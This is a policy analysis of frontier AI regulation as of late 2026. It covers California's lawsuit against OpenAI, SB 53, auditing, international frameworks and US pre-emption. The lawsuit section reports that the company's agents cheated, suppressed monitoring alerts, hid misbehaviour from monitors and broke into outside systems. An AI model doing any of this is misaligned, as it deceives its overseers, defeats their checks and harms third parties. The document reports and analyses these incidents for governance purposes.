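California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. The main claims do not depend on SB 53, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

In his public nuisance claim, Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and so endangered critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

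He alleges that OpenAI misled the public and its users with promises about safety while building models that cheat, hide their misbehaviour from monitors and attack third parties.

He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers risky. Either remedy could cost the company far more than a fine under SB 53.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that since July the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from instructions. He said OpenAI would keep working with Bonta's office.

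The point about other laboratories is accurate, since Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed similar break-ins. But it is a better argument against singling out OpenAI than against liability, because a danger common in an industry can still be foreseeable to each company in it. The nuisance claim looks harder to prove. A public nuisance has to affect a community or a considerable number of people. This attack hit one company and is over, so Bonta will have to show a continuing danger. California courts have read the doctrine broadly before, though. In 2017 an appeals court upheld an order making former sellers of lead paint pay to remove it from older homes, because they had promoted it while knowing the danger.

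The deception claim depends on comparing what OpenAI promised with what it knew. A lawsuit is a good way to make that comparison because the state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. The state could then learn why OpenAI continued the test after an internal alert in June, which no reporting law has required the company to explain.

Bonta's evidence against OpenAI includes the company's own disclosure in October that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its research report finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A rival's lawyers may conclude that publishing less is safer. Bonta also complains about a lack of transparency, so withholding information would be risky too, but only for a company that someone has already caught.

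### Carnegie on the first year of SB 53

On 10 November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53 and similar laws. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, also helped lead the 2025 report to Governor Newsom that gave the approach its name, so the guide is a sympathetic assessment.

Singer and his co-authors describe an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Under the law, companies design their own safety practices and disclose their reasoning, and public bodies check their claims. Singer and his co-authors find that dangers that were hypothetical when the law passed, such as models breaking into outside databases, have since been documented. They expect such incidents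 to become more frequent and more serious.

They consider the law a critical first step and recommend that California do three more things:

- build up the organisations that can evaluate models and assess companies' claims;
- make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents;
- prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make progress much faster.

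California also has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and which incident reports to prioritize. According to the Carnegie paper, these early choices will probably shape the system for years, both in California and elsewhere, since New York and Illinois have copied much of it.

The second recommendation is the most urgent. The state's emergency office concluded in August that the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold, so the law did not cover the best-known AI incident of its first year. A reporting system cannot produce the evidence it was designed to collect if its definition of an incident excludes most of that evidence. The first official summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027, so for now even a careful study has little official data.

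### Objections to audits, and possible remedies

Audits can become a formality. The risk is greatest when a company writes its own standard, because an auditor can then truthfully certify compliance even if the standard is worthless. A common template, such as the one from Delaney and colleagues, would make omissions visible and let officials compare companies, but companies can also learn to fill in a template as a formality. Letting auditors choose some of their own tests and pick records at random is a better protection, because the company can't prepare only the files it expects them to open.

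The objection about money has better evidence. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes an experiment by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues in Gujarat, India, where factories hired and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Many of these auditors falsely reported readings just under the legal limit. The researchers assigned other auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone repeat a sample of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less.

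A state could copy all of this for AI, with developers paying into the fund and officials choosing the auditor. It would not work quite as well, because a second inspector can check a smoke reading by measuring again, but may honestly disagree with the first about whether a model is safe. Refusing payment makes an evaluator only partly independent. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, but the wish to keep other companies willing to invite investigators still affected some of its drafting. Even an unpaid evaluator depends on a company if it needs that company's permission to enter, and a legal right of access would remove that dependence.

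There are also few qualified auditors. By the time *Trust but Verify* appeared, one of its contributors had moved to Anthropic, one of its advisers to OpenAI, and another contributor to California's emergency office. Such moves spread knowledge, and the report discloses them, but an auditor who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason to be lenient with it. Banning auditors from joining a company for a year or two after auditing it would help, but would make the job harder to fill.

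Governments find it even harder to hire. California assigned incident reports to an office that mainly handles fires, floods and earthquakes, and a developer can offer an AI specialist several times a state salary. Charging developers for their own supervision would help, and New York's Department of Financial Services already recovers its costs from the banks and insurers it supervises. The EU can bring in outside experts for a single evaluation. American states could also share the work, because the laws in California and New York are so similar that one team could review a company's framework for both. Governments would still need a few permanent staff who understand the subject well enough to know when an auditor's report is wrong.

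## How the national frameworks compare

A country can have strict rules for one procedure and make another voluntary. The table compares whole frameworks as they stood in December 2026.

| | Legal force | Models covered | Risks covered | Incident duty | Role before release | Power to stop a release | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UK** | Guidance and agreements | Those that developers submit | Misuse, loss of control | None specific to AI | UK AISI tests by consent | None specific to AI | Some test results |
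| **US federal** | Voluntary order, plus export law | Closed models past a secret threshold | Mainly hacking | None | Up to 30 days' access, by consent | Export licence, as in June 2026 | The order, but not the framework |
| **California and New York** | Statute (New York from 1 January 2027) | Above 10^26 operations | Catastrophic harm | Yes, narrowly defined | Developer publishes its own assessment | None in these laws | Safety frameworks, risk summaries, yearly incident summary |
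| **EU** | Statute, plus a voluntary Code | General-purpose, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Systemic risks, including to rights | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Notification; model report from Code signatories | Commission can restrict or recall | Summary of training data |
| **China** | Binding rules | Public services that could sway opinion | Mostly content and security | Yes, under content and cybersecurity rules | Assessment and filing | Officials can refuse the filing | Test criteria, list of filed services |
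| **South Korea** | Statute and decree | Safety duties from 10^26 operations | General safety, rights, infrastructure | None in the AI statute | Developer assesses risks | Minister can order a company to end a breach | Labels on AI output |
| **Japan** | Law without penalties, plus guidance | AI in general | Broad | Only in government purchasing | Checks before government use | None specific to AI | Guidelines |

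### Strict about different things

China controls launches most tightly, but its binding rules contain little about catastrophic risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) finds that these rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems.

Chinese officials do plan for more serious incidents. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 a national standards committee updated a safety framework that covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. It also issued emergency guidelines that sort AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. But companies don't have to follow either document. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make developers test for catastrophic abilities and keep a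 safety framework, as California already requires of large developers.

California has the opposite gap. Its law is about mass casualties and billion-dollar losses, but no official can use it to delay a launch.

The EU comes closest to covering both, although much of the detail is in its voluntary Code of Practice. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code has less legal weight than it seems. Only formal European technical standards create a legal presumption that a company complies with the AI Act, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. A 2026 amendment to the Act also removed the Commission's power to extend a code to companies that had not signed it.

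The frameworks also set different computing thresholds, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but falls below the thresholds in California, New York and South Korea.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Framework Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of the largest models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and set up a system for handling safety incidents. They send the results to the science ministry. The risks the Act names include harm to infrastructure, public health and fundamental rights, but not weapons or loss of control.

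Neither South Korea's Act nor its decree requires developers to report serious incidents. According to Schwab and colleagues, the country's only such provision is in voluntary guidelines for the financial sector. Under these, a financial company should tell its supervisor immediately if an AI incident that could spread through the system has occurred or may occur. A bank might therefore report a failing model that its developer has no duty to report. The words "may occur" cover near misses, so this trigger is broader than California's, but the guidelines set no penalty for failing to report. In July 2026 the government was consulting on a further rule for the largest models, which may close part of the gap.

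Japan's 2025 law to promote AI asks companies to cooperate with government policy but has no penalties. The country's firmest requirements are in a 2026 purchasing guideline, which applies only to companies that supply generative AI to the government. These suppliers must pass checks before release and again after a major update.

This may understate the force of ministry guidance in Japan. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that Japanese companies take such guidance to mean "obey". That is one person's account, and a Californian developer with few ties to the ministries would have less reason to read it that way.

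### One launch in four cities

Suppose a large developer launches a chatbot in London, San Francisco, Brussels and Beijing on 1 December 2026. The developer trained the model with more than 10^26 operations, keeps the weights private and has signed the EU's Code. This example excludes the licences that any foreign internet company needs in China.

| City | What it must have done by launch | What officials only request |
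|---|---|---|
| London | Nothing specific to frontier models, though general laws such as data protection apply | Early access for the UK AISI; a published safety framework |
| San Francisco | Published a safety framework and followed it; published a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments | Up to 30 days' access for federal testers, if the model is covered; a say in who the early users are |
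| Brussels | Notified the Commission that the model passed the threshold; tested it, reduced systemic risks and secured it; published a summary of its training data | Signing the Code, which then commits it to a full model report |
| Beijing | Assessed the service, filed the results and waited for acceptance; labelled AI-generated content | Tests for catastrophic abilities; an emergency plan |

Only the Beijing launch needs an official's agreement. If the filing takes until January, the developer can still launch in the other three cities on time, unless the US government intervenes as it did in June.

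Suppose tests before release show that a model can break into a well-defended company without help. In the UK, no AI law requires the developer to delay the release. In California, the developer must do whatever its own safety framework promised for this case, which might be very little. In the EU, it must reduce the risk, and the European Commission could restrict the model if it does not. In China, the developer's regulatory filing might still succeed, because the required tests mostly concern the content of the model's answers.

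The developer would also need to adapt the chatbot for Beijing, where it must refuse questions it answers elsewhere. Requirements in the other three cities differ mainly in paperwork. Christoph, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, argues that this weakens the EU's influence abroad, since a company can give Europeans full documentation and everyone else the minimum. Iradukunda, whom they also cite, replies that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that making a weaker version for other markets would cost money. Both can be right, since a user in London would probably get the safeguards built for Brussels, but British officials would have no right to see the report that explains them.

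### Federal and state law in the United States

A developer in San Francisco answers to both the state and the federal government. Under the US constitutional doctrine of pre-emption, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can bar states from regulating a subject at all.

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Zhang and colleagues note that a president still generally needs an act of Congress to pre-empt these laws. The department could argue that a state law burdens trade between states, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld California's rules on pork from out-of-state farms.

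Members of Congress have tried several times to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Republicans were promoting similar language again by November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

The most detailed attempt is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bipartisan proposal by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. They released it on 4 June 2026 as a 269-page draft for comment, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). It offers the industry a trade:

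- **What states would lose.** For three years they could not pass or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models", in the words quoted by Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.
- **What developers would have to do.** Large developers would have to address catastrophic risks and disclose them. They would also face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).
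- **Who would be left out.** Most companies that only use AI would fall outside the draft's direct scope, as PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) notes.

The draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). It would extend until fiscal year 2035 the 2015 law that protects companies that share information about cyber threats, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

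Two audits a year would be stricter than anything the states require, since Illinois requires only one a year, starting in 2028. But the phrase about "development" is unclear in some cases. California's duty to publish a safety framework plainly targets developers, but a duty to report an injury that happens after release is harder to classify, and a court might have to decide.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft in July, also proposes audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner. By mid-September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills, as Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development.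 Here are five bills to watch*.

The state laws on frontier models differ little so far, because New York and Illinois copied much of California's text. Supporters of pre-emption still have a fair point that fifty different laws would be unmanageable and that national security is a federal matter. The bigger danger is that Congress passes the freeze on state laws without the duties. American developers would then have almost no compulsory safety rules written for frontier models until about 2030, and officials who wanted to stop a dangerous release would have to rely on laws such as the export rules.

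### Two attempts to count

Two studies from 2026 measure how common these arrangements are, by different methods.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses 24 countries, including the United States and China. The Conference, based in Beijing, grew out of China's annual internet summit. The writing group came from the Conference and Chinese research institutions, though Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-led the project. Contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax, which build AI models and so have a stake in how governments regulate them.

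The researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country using public documents dated up to 31 August 2026. They grouped the answers into 22 indicators and gave each country a tier for each indicator, from S (highest) through A, B and C to D. They treat S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". They publish no overall scores or rankings.

Only about a quarter of the countries, or roughly six, reached S or A on incident reporting and near-miss sharing, compared with about two-thirds on setting standards. To reach A on incident reporting, a country needs an official channel for AI incidents, a legal duty to use it, and a published record since 2024 of officials handling a particular incident.

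Under these criteria, a country can reach A, or even S, without covering near misses at all. A country that keeps all the reports it receives secret cannot reach either tier, however well its officials use them. EU law counts separately for France, Germany and Italy, so one statute can raise all three scores. Only about a fifth of countries reached S or A on the indicator for deployment controls, which requires a recent case in which officials suspended or restricted a system. A government with strong powers but no occasion to use them would therefore score lower.

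Schwab and colleagues cover 19 countries and territories plus the EU, which they chose because none hosts a developer at the frontier. They leave out the United States and China. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers read the official texts of laws, guidance, strategies and bills, and outside experts checked the findings for each place. If a completed search found no rule, the researchers recorded a "confirmed absence", so readers can distinguish a country without a rule from one that nobody examined.

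The study covers twenty jurisdictions and has 105 records on serious incident reporting. Of these, 27 describe a required or recommended duty, and 78 confirm the absence of one. A jurisdiction with many AI documents can add several absences, so it is more informative that ten of the twenty have no duty of their own, and that outside the EU no provider of a general-purpose model has a binding duty to report serious incidents. Only three of the 27 set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Two are EU rules, and the third covers AI in Brazil's courts.

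The share of records with a duty (26%) is close to the Conference's figure of a quarter of countries, but the two figures measure different things, so neither is evidence for the other.

Neither count measures whether anyone files reports or whether officials read them. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge this, and the World Internet Conference warns that finding no evidence of an arrangement does not prove there is none. Events in 2026 showed how much practice can differ from the written rules. California would count as having a reporting duty, but its officials concluded that the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold. Britain has no such duty, but its institute investigated a serious incident in its own test and published the details.

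### What became of Britain's 2023 menu

Britain chose guidance over law in October 2023, and other governments have since made parts of its list compulsory.

| Suggestion in 2023 | What became a duty, and where | What stayed voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Capability scaling | Published safety frameworks in California, in New York from 2027 and in Illinois from 2028 | Pausing when safeguards are not ready |
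| Evaluations and red teaming | Testing in the EU and, mostly for content, in China | Letting outsiders test before release |
| Information sharing | Incident reports in the EU and California, and in New York and Illinois from 2027 | Reports of near misses; warnings to other developers |
| Security | Adequate protection for models with systemic risk in the EU | Meeting a named level of security |
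| Vulnerability reports | Reports of software flaws in the EU and China | A channel for reporting jailbreaks |
| Identifying AI-generated material | Labels in China, the EU and South Korea | A common technical method |
| Research on risks | None | All of it |
| Monitoring misuse | Action against illegal content in China | Rehearsing a quick withdrawal |
| Data controls | Summary of training data in the EU; checks on data in China | Removing material on weapons or hacking |

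In California, some of the voluntary items still bind a large developer that has promised them in its safety framework.

Companies can meet most of the new duties by producing a document, a label or a test result. The items that stayed voluntary would more often delay a launch, let outsiders examine an unfinished product or reveal an embarrassing failure. The 2023 guidance could include these items because companies were free to refuse them, so the breadth of the British list is weak evidence that guidance achieves more than law.

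Guidance has advantages over statute. The British government published its list within weeks of asking companies for their policies, and it could admit that it did not know how to handle jailbreaks. A statute is harder to correct. California's law requires developers to report stolen weights only if the theft causes injury or death, and the legislature would have to vote again to remove that condition. Voluntary cooperation has also given the UK AISI early access to leading models, which the AI Office does not routinely get under the EU's law.

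But the institute has no statutory mandate, and it cannot make a developer submit a model or fix what the tests find.

In July 2024 Britain's newly elected Labour government said it would seek to legislate for the most powerful models. Two years later, Schwab and colleagues found no British statute on AI as a whole. Of the sixteen British documents they mapped, only two were binding law, and each applied to a single sector. Britain has therefore not turned any of the nine items on the menu it wrote into a general duty on frontier developers.

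The record supports setting basic duties in law and leaving the details to guidance. A short British statute could require developers to report serious incidents and give the institute access to their models, while leaving the institute free to change its tests as models improve. The main risk is that foreign developers would delay or skip a British launch to avoid these duties. That risk is smaller now that the EU, a much larger market, requires incident reports and can demand access to models.
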